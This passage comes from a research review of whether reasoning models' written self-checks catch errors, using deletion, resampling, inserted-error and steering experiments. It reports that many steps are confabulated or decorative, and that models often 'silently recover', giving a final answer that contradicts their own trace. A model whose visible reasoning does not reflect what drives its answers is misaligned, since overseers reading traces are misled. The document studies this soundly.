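| Below 0.3 | No | Agreement |
| Below 0.3 | Yes | Mismatch |

A confabulated step is one that falls under a mismatch and during which the probability changes by less than 0.02.

These definitions exclude most failing runs. Suppose a model in the hall example has settled on 359 and has never written the right answer, 369. If it also gives 369 a low probability, that counts as agreement, so no step at that point can be confabulated. A check that corrects the answer would also sharply raise the probability of 369, which is a second reason it can't count as confabulated. Failing runs can be included only under the last row, where the trace has mentioned the right answer but the model gives it a low probability.

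The second row also leaves out many ordinary checks. Once the model has settled on the right answer and stated it, everything that follows counts as agreement, so most confabulated steps must come before the answer appears in the trace. In one published example, the model already gave the right name a probability of 0.97 when it went on to calculate the average speeds of five runners, but those calculations were not checks of a stated answer.

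Li and colleagues then examined 314 runs containing 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the settled answer never changed during these steps. They argue that genuine checking would have produced at least a few revisions, but the 0.02 limit excludes most steps that contain a revision. The probability of the right answer also stayed above 0.3 in these runs and averaged 0.85. The result shows how checks or other steps behave when there is nothing to correct, which neither side disputes.

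The overwriting test intervenes on the text, so it does not depend on that argument. In 1,733 runs, Li and colleagues replaced one confabulated step with the same amount of text from another problem, kept the rest of the trace and asked for a final answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.78), and chance alone would very often produce a change at least this large. Overwriting a randomly chosen step in the same runs lowered accuracy by 2.1 points.

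Overwriting a step could leave the answer unchanged even if the step had mattered, because the later text stays in place. Suppose we overwrite the sentence in which the model corrects the result of 398 ÷ 24 to 17, but keep the lines with the corrected total and the answer 369. The model can read the answer from those lines. The experiment shows that the final answer no longer depends on the overwritten sentence once the later lines are there, but that sentence may still have caused the model to write them.

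The average also combines opposite results. Overwriting a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA and raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Both differences are statistically significant.

In a third test, Li and colleagues cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step and asked the model for its answer there. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at a random step. They had chosen the confabulated step where the right answer's probability was highest, so an advantage over a random step is unsurprising. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was only 2.8 points, and on MATH-500 it disappeared. These figures compare one cut with another, so they don't measure how much accuracy the model lost by not finishing the trace.

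### Deleting a sentence and letting the model continue

Bogdan and colleagues avoid leaving later text in place. They delete a sentence and let the model write everything from that point on again, 100 times. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. When the model replaces the deleted sentence with one that means much the same, they leave that continuation out. The importance of the sentence is the distance between the two sets of answers:

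importance = D_KL[p(answer without the sentence) ‖ p(answer with the sentence)]

This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that without a check, 80 of 100 continuations in the hall example end at 359 and 20 at 369. With the check, 30 end at 359 and 70 at 369. Using natural logarithms, the importance of the check is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. A harmful check that reduced the number of right answers from 80 to 30 would also score 0.53, because the measure shows how much a sentence changes the distribution of answers but not whether it makes right answers more common.

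The traces in this experiment are better suited to testing the backup claim than those in the other experiments. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 mathematics problems and picked 10 that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct final answer and one with an incorrect answer. They analysed only the sentences before the model had converged, meaning before more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. The sample therefore includes many cases of wrong reasoning and excludes checks that only repeat a settled answer. But the main results average over both kinds of trace, and 20 traces from one model are too few to show much about checks in general.

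In these results, sentences that make a plan or manage uncertainty mattered more than those that recall facts or calculate. Bogdan and colleagues don't single out self-checking sentences as important, but their self-checking category would tend to include checks that confirm a result, while checks that find an error would tend to be labeled as managing uncertainty. Their example of self-checking is a calculation that ends in "Correct", and their example of managing uncertainty begins "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The high importance of sentences that manage uncertainty could therefore come partly from checks that find errors, although that category also includes expressions of confusion and changes of plan.

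In one case, the model made a natural error and then corrected it. It was asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first proposed 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which needs only three digits. The expected accuracy of the continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began to convert the number to decimal. It worked out 419,430, found that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with 20 and eventually explained it.

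The model decided to recheck in sentence 12, but accuracy was still low after that sentence. Deciding to check was apparently not enough, and the run recovered when the model chose a method that did not repeat its faulty digit count. If it had counted the digits the same way again, it might well have confirmed 20.

Bogdan and colleagues also applied early stopping throughout the trace, forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence. This did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had only begun the conversion and still could not give the right answer. An experimenter who cuts a check off soon after it starts may therefore wrongly conclude that it contributed nothing.

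Letting the model continue creates a different problem, because it can write a new check to replace the deleted one. Suppose that in a failing run, 90 per cent of continuations reach the right answer when the original check is present. When we delete it, the model checks its work later in 80 per cent of continuations, with the same success rate, and never recovers otherwise. Accuracy is then 72 per cent, so the original check appears to add only 18 points, even though checking of some kind adds 90. Excluding continuations that replace the deleted sentence with a similar one doesn't solve this, because that filter examines only the sentence written in its place and misses later checks.

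Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully account for cases where several later routes lead to the same result, and that they do not formally examine error correction. One possible remedy is to delete the check each time it reappears. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is. For a failing run, it would be useful to compare continuations where the model can check its work with continuations where every new check is also deleted.

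## Experiments that make the earlier reasoning fail

Researchers can cause failing runs instead of waiting for them to occur. Some have altered the numbers in a trace the model has already written, and others have inserted a wrong sum and let the model continue reasoning from it.

### Altering the numbers that come before a check

Zhao and colleagues measure a step's influence on the answer with a True-Thinking Score. They treat each sentence as a step. To score one, they randomly shift its numbers by 1, 2 or 3, or delete the sentence if it has none. They cut the trace off right after the step, add the words "The final result is" and record the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave after the full trace. The step's effect is the difference in this probability when the step is intact and when it is altered.

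They measure the effect twice, once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. Call the two effects a and b:

- a = P(original answer with the step intact) − P(original answer with the step altered), when the earlier steps are intact
- b = the same difference when the earlier steps are altered

The score averages the sizes of the two effects and ignores their signs:

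True-Thinking Score = (|a| + |b|)/2

In the hall example, the alterations might turn "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408" and "408 − 39 = 369" into "18 × 22 = 343 + 67 = 410" and "407 − 41 = 370". If we treat the whole check as one step, the probabilities could look like this (the figures are invented):

| Earlier steps | Check | Probability of 369 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.98 |
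| Altered | Intact | 0.70 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 |

Here a is 0 and b is 0.6, as we would expect of a pure backup, and the score is 0.3. A step with an effect of 0.3 in both conditions gets the same score, although it influences the answer whether or not anything has gone wrong. The score therefore can't identify backups without separate values for a and b. Zhao and colleagues found many steps whose two effects differ widely, and they combine the effects because a step can matter in either way. But they sort only the low-scoring steps by type, so their results don't show how many checks resemble the one in the table.

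### What a score near zero shows

A score near zero is more informative, because both effects must then be small. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at or below 0.005. For such a step, |a| and |b| add up to at most 0.01, so the step changed the model's confidence in its answer by at most one percentage point, even when all the numbers before it were wrong. A working backup should change it by far more. Checks with such low scores therefore provide evidence against the backup claim that ordinary deletions do not.

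Over 30 per cent of steps score this low when Kimi-K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, works on MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH500 comes. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share is nearly 60 per cent. These figures don't measure the share of checks that are idle, because they cover steps of every kind and most of the low-scoring ones are ordinary calculations. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked on AIME problems, only 6.4 per cent of its steps scored above 0.3, so the invented check would rank near the top.

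Some low-scoring steps are clearly checks. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then worked through it again after the word "Check". Altering the numbers in that check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than a hundred-billionth, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. In another trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculated the same expression to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

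b can be zero for two different reasons. Suppose that after the alterations, the model gives 369 a probability of 0.97 with either the intact check or the altered one. The alterations did no harm, perhaps because the model can still work out the answer from the question, so the check wasn't needed. If both probabilities are 0.02, the run was failing and the correct check didn't help. The score is the same in both cases because it contains only differences. It would be a stronger test of backups if it left out steps where altering the earlier numbers hardly lowered the model's confidence.

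The more damaging case does occur. Zhao and colleagues show a model that gives a wrong answer after they alter the earlier numbers, even though it has a correct self-verification step available. They collected more cases like this for experiments on the model's internal activity. In a companion example, a model follows its check and recovers the right answer. So some checks affect the answer when earlier reasoning fails and others don't, but we can't tell from two examples how common each is.

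### What the model can copy from a check

The intact check in the table contains the correct answer, 369, because the model wrote it during a sound run. A model that sees this check after a list of garbled sums can copy that number. In a real failing run, the model would write its check after reaching 359 and would begin by adding 39 to 359. To serve as a backup, the model must write a correct check after making a mistake and then use it. A large b shows only that the model would use a correct check if it had one.

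Another problem is that the reference answer is the model's original answer, whether or not it was right. If the original run ended at 359, a large b could mean that the step helps the model return to that wrong answer. The score also treats a step that pushes the model away from its original answer the same as one that pulls it back. It therefore measures whether the model uses a step. To count rescues, a researcher has to compare answers with the known solution and keep the sign of each effect.

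Forcing an early answer has the opposite bias. As in Bogdan and colleagues' early-stopping test, it can make a useful sentence appear to have no effect because the model must answer before it can use the sentence. Splitting checks into sentences makes this worse. When the procedure scores the second sentence of a check, it treats the first as an earlier step and alters its numbers too, which damages part of the backup being tested.

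### Removing the lowest-scoring steps

Zhao and colleagues also ranked the steps in each trace by score, removed some of them and asked the model to answer from the rest. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps lowered it quickly. If many low-scoring steps had been backups for one another, removing half of the trace at once, rather than one step at a time, should have exposed at least some of that redundancy.

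The result is good evidence that the model can do without much of the text in its traces, but it provides little evidence about backups. A check with a = 0 and b = 0.6 would score too high to fall in the bottom half. The remaining steps also kept their original numbers, so the pruned traces were mostly as sound as the full ones.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces after pruning them by half. In fresh runs on MATH, its reasoning shrank from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. (This is a cut of a third, although the paper reports 66 per cent, which is the share that remained.) On GSM8K, its reasoning shrank from 349 to 279 tokens and its accuracy rose from 76 to 87 per cent. Some of these fresh runs must have gone wrong along the way, so the experiment tests the loss of low-scoring steps more fairly than pruning a finished trace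 does. The overall scores don't show whether the missing steps had corrected few runs or the training improved first attempts enough to make up for their loss.

### Inserting a wrong sum

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, let the model keep reasoning after an error. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution to each problem, make an arithmetic mistake at the earliest plausible point and stop. They placed this text at the start of the reasoning model's trace, and the model then finished the trace and wrote its response. They compared both the trace's conclusion and the final answer with the known solution.

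In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text gives 3 + 4 as 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded in its trace that she makes $20. But in its final response, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, $18.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. The response shows the right sum in full, so the correction is hidden only in that the trace contains no acknowledgement of the mistake. "Silent recovery" is perhaps a better name, with "open recovery" for cases where the trace itself ends at the right answer.

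The experiment used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, the three R1 models recovered silently in 55 to 78 per cent of runs and openly in fewer than 6 per cent. On MATH500, they recovered silently in 41 to 59 per cent of runs. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered openly in 42.7 per cent of runs on GSM8K and 81.9 per cent on MATH500, and silently in about 20 per cent on GSM8K.

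The R1 models' results on GSM8K count against the backup claim. Their runs were failing and they could write as much as they wanted while looking for a very simple mistake, but their written reasoning almost never corrected it. Qwen3-4B's results are much more favourable, because most of its MATH500 traces reached the right answer after a bad start. However, checks may not explain all of these recoveries. A trace counts as recovered if its final answer is right, so the figure includes runs in which the model tried another approach and never went back to the faulty sum.

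In one published trace, a check failed to correct an error. Phan and colleagues added the word "Wait" after DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had reached $20 in the duck problem. The model wrote that this didn't seem right and said it would double-check. But it reused the wrong total of 6 eggs instead of adding 3 and 4 again, repeated that the woman sells 10, and confirmed $20. The final response still gave the correct answer, $18, so someone who looked only at the first part of the trace and the final answer might well conclude that the check had corrected the error.

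Across all runs, however, adding "Wait" helped. On GSM8K, it lowered silent recovery by the 32-billion-parameter model from 74 to 30 per cent, which Phan and colleagues attribute to the model fixing more errors openly. Final accuracy also improved in their further tests, which added the word each time the model was about to stop reasoning. Prompting a model to reconsider can therefore lead to a correct answer despite an inserted error, even if individual checks sometimes repeat the error.

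### Memory or a fresh calculation

GSM8K and MATH500 are public, so the models may have memorised the answers in training and could then give them no matter what the trace contained. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. The R1 models recovered silently in 69 to 72 per cent of runs on the new problems, and Qwen3-4B in 49 per cent, up from 20 per cent on the originals. Memorised answers can't explain these figures. The rates for the two smallest models may have risen because the rewritten problems were easier, since the instructions asked for reasoning that was easy to follow.

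A model might also ignore the faulty trace and solve the problem again while writing its response. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question at that stage, which left the model with only the faulty trace. The largest R1 model still recovered in 67 per cent of runs on GSM8K, compared with 74 per cent when it could see the question. They also made the response begin with "Based on my thinking above", and the rate was 63 per cent.

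They conclude that the model isn't just ignoring its trace. But hiding the question only stops the model from starting over from the question itself. The trace still contains the question's numbers, so the model can recalculate from those. In the duck problem, for example, a model that reads "3 + 4 = 6" can add 3 and 4 again. On MATH500, making the response begin with a reference to the earlier thinking lowered the largest model's recovery rate from 54 to 32 per cent, which suggests that at least some recoveries depended on the model setting its earlier reasoning aside.

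In another version, Phan and colleagues ended the trace immediately after the wrong sum. Qwen3-4B then got at least 80 per cent of the GSM8K problems right, compared with about 63 per cent when it could continue reasoning. More reasoning seems to have made this error harder to correct, perhaps because each new line built on the wrong number and made it seem better supported. A check in such a run has to make up for the harm done by the steps between the error and the check.

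### A second backup can hide the first

Silent recovery acts as a backup to the written check, and it can make a useful check appear to have no effect. Suppose the run with a slip has reached 359. With the check, the trace corrects this to 369. Without it, the trace ends at 359, but the model recalculates the sum in its response and gives 369. Deleting the check therefore changes the trace's conclusion but not the final answer.

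We can put a figure on this. Let c be the share of failing runs in which the check corrects the trace, and s the share in which the model would recover silently if the trace stayed wrong. If the two are independent, the share of failing runs that end right is c + (1 − c)s with the check and s without it. The difference is:

effect of the check on final answers = c(1 − s)

A check that corrects 40 per cent of failing runs would add only about 10 percentage points to final accuracy on those runs when s is 74 per cent, as for the largest R1 model on GSM8K, and about 36 points when s is 9 per cent. These figures assume that the two backups succeed independently. That assumption is probably too generous, because errors that are easy for one backup are likely to be easy for the other, so the check would add even less.

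Experimenters can reveal the check's effect by scoring the trace's conclusion as well as the final answer, as Phan and colleagues do. Forcing a short answer immediately after the trace leaves less room for silent recovery, since the model can't write out a new calculation. However, someone deciding whether to use checks cares about the final answer. If the model would recover without the check, the check has little practical value, even if it works well.

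### Recovery from the model's own errors

High rates of silent recovery would be a serious difficulty for every experiment that deletes checks, if they also applied to errors the model makes itself. They don't seem to. Phan and colleagues ran the same four models without any inserted errors and found that a wrong trace led to a right answer in at most 1.9 per cent of runs. That is a share of all runs, most of which had nothing to recover from. Dividing by the number of wrong traces gives a fairer comparison:

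| Model | GSM8K, inserted error | GSM8K, own error | MATH500, inserted error | MATH500, own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 5% | 6–11% | 0% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55% | 11% | 41% | 0% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 7% | 58% | 9% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 9% | 54% | 8% |

The paper gives two figures for Qwen3-4B on MATH500. The columns for inserted errors show shares of all runs with an error, including those that recovered openly. These rates are even higher if we count only the runs whose trace stayed wrong, at about 35 per cent for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. The MATH500 figures for the models' own errors come from fewer than 30 wrong traces per model, and the 9 per cent represents two recoveries. But the gap is wide for all three R1 models on both sets of problems.

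The two groups of runs differ in ways that explain much of the gap without Phan and colleagues' suggestion that models hardly use their ability to criticise when nobody has inserted an error. GPT-5 inserted errors into every problem, including the many that the model would normally get right. A model that solves over 90 per cent of GSM8K problems can often redo the sum correctly. Its own wrong traces, however, come mostly from problems it finds hard, and they exclude every error it corrected before the end of its reasoning.

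Inserted errors probably also differ from the ones a model makes itself. A capable model would rarely write 3 + 4 = 6, so if an experimenter inserts that error, the model has a good chance of getting the sum right when it checks. But a model that misreads a question may well misread it again during the check, which is a common-cause failure.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

A model might also treat inserted text differently from its own reasoning. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tests a version of this by presenting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own response, which the model then continues. Let u be the share of right answers when the error appears to come from the user and m the share when it appears to come from the model. Then:

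blind spot = 1 − m/u

The errors come from three collections. The first consists of trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second contains GSM8K solutions with reasoning errors inserted by GPT-4.1, and the third contains mistakes that language models made in real solutions. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent, so these models were about a third as likely to get the right answer when the error appeared to be their own.

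Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for their own errors. On the altered GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 92 per cent of the time when the error appeared to be its own and 89 per cent when it appeared to be the user's. On the trivial questions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored only 46 per cent when the error appeared to be its own, against 91 per cent when it appeared to be the user's, but the difference was small for mistakes taken from real solutions. In most cases, then, reasoning models seem about as likely to correct text in their own responses as text from someone else, which removes one objection to inserting errors, at least for the larger models.

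Tsui also prompted models without reasoning training to check their work by adding "Wait" after the error in their responses. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy over the three collections rose from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent. On average, adding the word reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. These models could correct the errors but seldom started to unprompted, so a trace without correction is weak evidence that the model can't correct itself. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that contain few examples of correction.

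Errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected were much harder to catch. When Tsui presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. This sample again favours hard errors, because it excludes any mistake that the model caught while writing. Tsui treats these figures as a lower limit on the share of its own errors that a model could have caught, and says that the 64.5 per cent blind spot reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

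### Raising doubt where the model went wrong

A better comparison would use the model's own errors on problems it can solve. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) comes close to this. Four models attempted each mathematics problem several times and stated their confidence after every step. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in between 15 and 85 per cent of its attempts and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first error in each trace. Theron checked a sample of 30 traces by hand and agreed with Claude's choice of step in 28. The four models are ordinary instruction-following models, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models.

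The search found 2,017 traces with an error, and 231 of them (11 per cent) still ended at the right answer. In some of these, a second error may have cancelled the first. The models showed almost no sign of detecting their mistakes. Their average stated confidence at the first wrong step was between 95 and 99.9 per cent. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at that step in fewer than 9 per cent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than 2 per cent for the other models.

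Theron then cut traces off just after the first error, edited them and let the model continue. One condition set the model's stated confidence in its work to 95 per cent, and another set it to 10 per cent. A third kept the original confidence and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" that named the wrong step. The experiment supplies the verdict that a successful check would reach, without adding the full check, so researchers can study repair without first waiting for the model to detect anything.

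Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14.7 billion parameters, took part in both Theron's experiment and Tsui's, which allows a rough comparison of inserted errors with its own:

| Phi-4's right answers after an error | Inserted errors, Tsui | Its own errors, Theron |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt to reconsider | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| After "Wait" (Tsui) or a "Wait" sentence naming the wrong step (Theron) | 70.1% | 43.0% |

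Phi-4 did much worse with its own errors, even though Theron's prompt told it where to look. Part of the gap must come from differences in difficulty, because the two studies used different problems and Tsui's included trivial ones. Theron also had only 25 of Phi-4's traces, so the true rate behind the 43 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 62 per cent. But Phi-4 had solved each of Theron's problems in some of its other attempts, so a lack of ability can't fully explain why it recovered from its own errors so rarely.

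Inserted errors therefore bias experiments in two directions. They are usually easier to notice and repair than natural errors, so experiments that use them can overstate how well checks work. They also increase silent recovery, which hides the effect of checks. We can't assume that these biases cancel out, or treat a rescue rate from inserted errors as an upper or lower limit on the natural rate.

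### What false doubt costs

Theron also lowered the stated confidence after steps that were right, in traces that were sound up to that point. Few of the other experiments measure rescue and damage separately in this way. The table gives the share of continuations that ended right:

| Model | After an error, 95% confidence | After an error, 10% confidence | After sound work, 95% confidence | After sound work, 10% confidence |
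|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Doubt rescued some failing runs in all four models and damaged some sound ones in all four. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often the doubt is justified. If a share π of the flagged steps are wrong, raising doubt improves accuracy when π × gain is greater than (1 − π) × loss, which is the earlier break-even condition applied to flagged steps:

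π > loss/(gain + loss)

Phi-4 gains 22.5 points from doubt after an error and loses 18.1 after sound work, so doubt helps on balance if at least 45 per cent of the flagged steps are wrong. The threshold is 36 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 67 per cent for Mistral-7B.

Theron also tried telling the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence fell below 50 per cent. With the low confidence in place, Phi-4 recovered from 38.5 per cent of its errors and Llama from 32.5 per cent, although Llama showed signs of going back over its work in 92 per cent of these continuations. Llama also reconsidered nearly every time after sound work, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 76 to 53 per cent. The extra instruction made Llama reconsider more often, but not much more selectively.

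The chance of a false alarm also grows with each step checked. Theron gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps. If the first error comes at step 6, the chance of no false alarm in the five sound steps before it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The same calculation applies to a model that checks itself at every step, although a false alarm does harm only if the model then abandons correct work.

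## What happens inside the network when a check works or fails

When a check fails to correct an earlier error, the model may not have detected the error, or it may have written a correct check and then not used the result. The final answer is wrong in both cases, so some researchers look inside the network to tell them apart.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces activations, lists of numbers that hold what the network has computed so far. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers find out what activations contain by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from them, such as whether an answer is right. They can also steer a model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector or direction, to its activations as it runs. A probe shows only that information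 is present, whereas steering and ablation (removing or disabling part of the network's computation) test whether it affects the output.

### Checking a sum against a target

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning gave the model a rigid output format, so its verdict on each attempt appears at a predictable place in the text. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tries one combination after another and marks each failure "not 28", until it reaches 40 × 14 ÷ 20 and writes "this works".

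A probe on the model's activations just before its verdict distinguished valid attempts from invalid ones with over 90 per cent accuracy in most layers. The probe also gave a "valid" direction and an "invalid" direction. In the published examples, adding one of these directions to the activations made the model accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one.

To compare a result with the target, the model has to look back at the target number. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads gave this number at least a tenth of their attention when the model had reached a correct solution. In 300 runs that the model had originally solved, they switched off either all 33 heads or just three of them. Either way, the model almost always rejected its correct solution and kept searching. Other ways of choosing heads found different small sets that also disabled the check when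 switched off, so these three are not the whole mechanism.

This is good evidence that the check has its own mechanism, but the experiment barely tests whether the check catches errors. All 300 runs contained a correct solution, so the experiment shows that the model lost its ability to confirm correct answers. A model that answers "not 28" every time would still reject every wrong attempt. In Countdown, the model stops searching only when an attempt passes the check, so the check helps decide the outcome of every run rather than serving as a backup. This is why disabling it does so much harm even in runs that contain a correct solution.

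The results were different in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that Lee and colleagues prompted with five worked games. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads to disrupt the check reliably. Even then, the model usually rejected its correct solution at first but reversed itself after a second written check, such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

### A signal that comes before the check

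Countdown gives the target in the question, so checking can be a simple comparison. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied trivia questions, where the model has nothing to compare its answer with. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, gave a short answer without written reasoning. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a final answer.

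Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues summarise this with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two things apart regardless of any general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Gemma's d′ was 1.67, where 0 would mean it accepted right and wrong answers equally often. Gemma changed nearly all the wrong answers it had flagged, but only about a third of the new answers were right. It also changed about a quarter of the wrong answers it had just accepted. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent, a net gain equal to 15 per cent of the first answers that were wrong.

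The probe in this study read the activations at the line break straight after the answer. The instruction to verify comes later in the text, and a language model can't look ahead, so whatever the probe detects is present before the model is asked to check. Given one error that Gemma later flagged and one that it missed, the probe rated the flagged one as more suspect 96 per cent of the time. A classifier that used Gemma's stated confidence and the probability it had given to the words of its answer did so 72 per cent of the time. Using the probability alone gave around 50 per cent, about the same as guessing.

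Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates a finished answer by a process partly separate from the one that produced it. This matters for backups because a check that relied on exactly the same signal as the first attempt would share all its mistakes. But a partly separate check can still be unreliable. Gemma missed about two-thirds of its errors, and the probe predicts Gemma's verdicts, including the many wrong ones.

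The model was also much better at catching errors that someone else had supplied. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its answers with plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o, it accepted 31 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. When it changed a supplied answer, its new answer was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Most of the supplied errors replaced answers the model had known, so the test was biased towards easy errors, as are tests that insert wrong sums into a trace.

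### An ablation that does nothing by itself

To test whether the model uses the signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at chosen positions with an average taken over other questions. The results at layer 27, out of 62, were:

| Activations replaced | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Line break after the answer | Within 0.06 of 1.20 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

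Ablating the line break alone has no apparent effect. But if we have already disabled the last token of the answer, ablating the line break lowers d′ by a further 0.51. The model seems to hold the signal in both places, and either can partly replace the other.

A second experiment supports this. Corrupting the answer throughout the network lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the original activations only at the line break, at layer 30, raised it to 0.89. Restoring them at two later positions had no effect, although a probe could also read the signal there. Being able to decode a signal is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

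It is unclear whether the line break is a backup that only matters after a failure, because both positions may carry the signal on every question. Disabling the last token also damages the model's record of the answer, which makes the task harder in another way. The same pattern appeared in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use this signal when they check their work, but they tested only models that answered without reasoning, so the link to written checks is a conjecture.

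### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also tried to strengthen error detection. They took 1,000 questions on which a model silently recovered from an inserted wrong sum, and paired each of these runs with a normal run on the same question. They averaged the model's activations as it wrote its final answer in each set of runs, then subtracted the average for the normal runs from the average for the recovered runs. They call the difference the critique vector. "Wait", "Nope" and "However" ranked near the top of the words this vector makes more likely.

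The vector comes from comparing two groups of runs, only one of which has corrupted traces, so it probably reflects corruption as well as recovery. Phan and colleagues report that activations also differ between recovered and unrecovered runs when all the traces are corrupted, which suggests that corruption alone doesn't explain the difference in activations.

In ProcessBench, a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or report that there is none. Adding the vector raised the share of errors located by about 5 percentage points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered the share. In one example from another test, a solution gives 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. Without the vector, the largest model rechecked the sum and again wrote that 9 + 20 is 30. With the vector added, it got 29 and reported the error.

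Steering also made Qwen3-4B reject somewhat more correct solutions, although its combined score still improved. As with the doubts that Theron inserted, some of the gain comes from making the model more likely to judge any solution wrong.

The effect on recovery looks larger. On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, Qwen3-4B normally reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time. This rose to nearly 90 per cent when Phan and colleagues added the vector and fell to just over 50 per cent when they subtracted it. But all of these runs contained an error, so the test could not show whether steering harms error-free reasoning.

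The gains mostly disappear on unaltered problems. Across 16 combinations of model and problem set, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. Several of the gains were on AIME sets, where a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B's gain on GSM8K, from 57.7 to 62.9 per cent, is hard to interpret because the same model got about 96 per cent of GSM8K right in the paper's other unaltered runs. Something about the steering test must have lowered the model's baseline score, and the vector may have partly offset that drop.

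### Making a model use a check it had ignored

After finding models that ignored a correct check, Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that controls whether a model uses a step. They took the difference between the average activations at steps with high True-Thinking Scores and those at steps with very low scores. They then added this difference, at one layer, to the activations of every token in a chosen step.

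The first test of the direction used steps with altered numbers that the model had ignored, so its answer was still right. Steering made the model follow the bad numbers and get the answer wrong in 55 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC problems, compared with 4 per cent for a random vector of the same size. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model on MATH, at 14 per cent compared with 5 per cent. On average, steering nearly tripled the attention the model paid to the step. The direction therefore seems to control how much a step influences the answer, whether or not the step is right, and would presumably give a faulty check more influence too.

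For the test on checks, Zhao and colleagues kept only cases in which the model ignored a correct check, followed earlier steps that had been altered, and gave a wrong answer. At the best-performing layer, applying the direction to the check produced the right answer in about 51 per cent of these cases.

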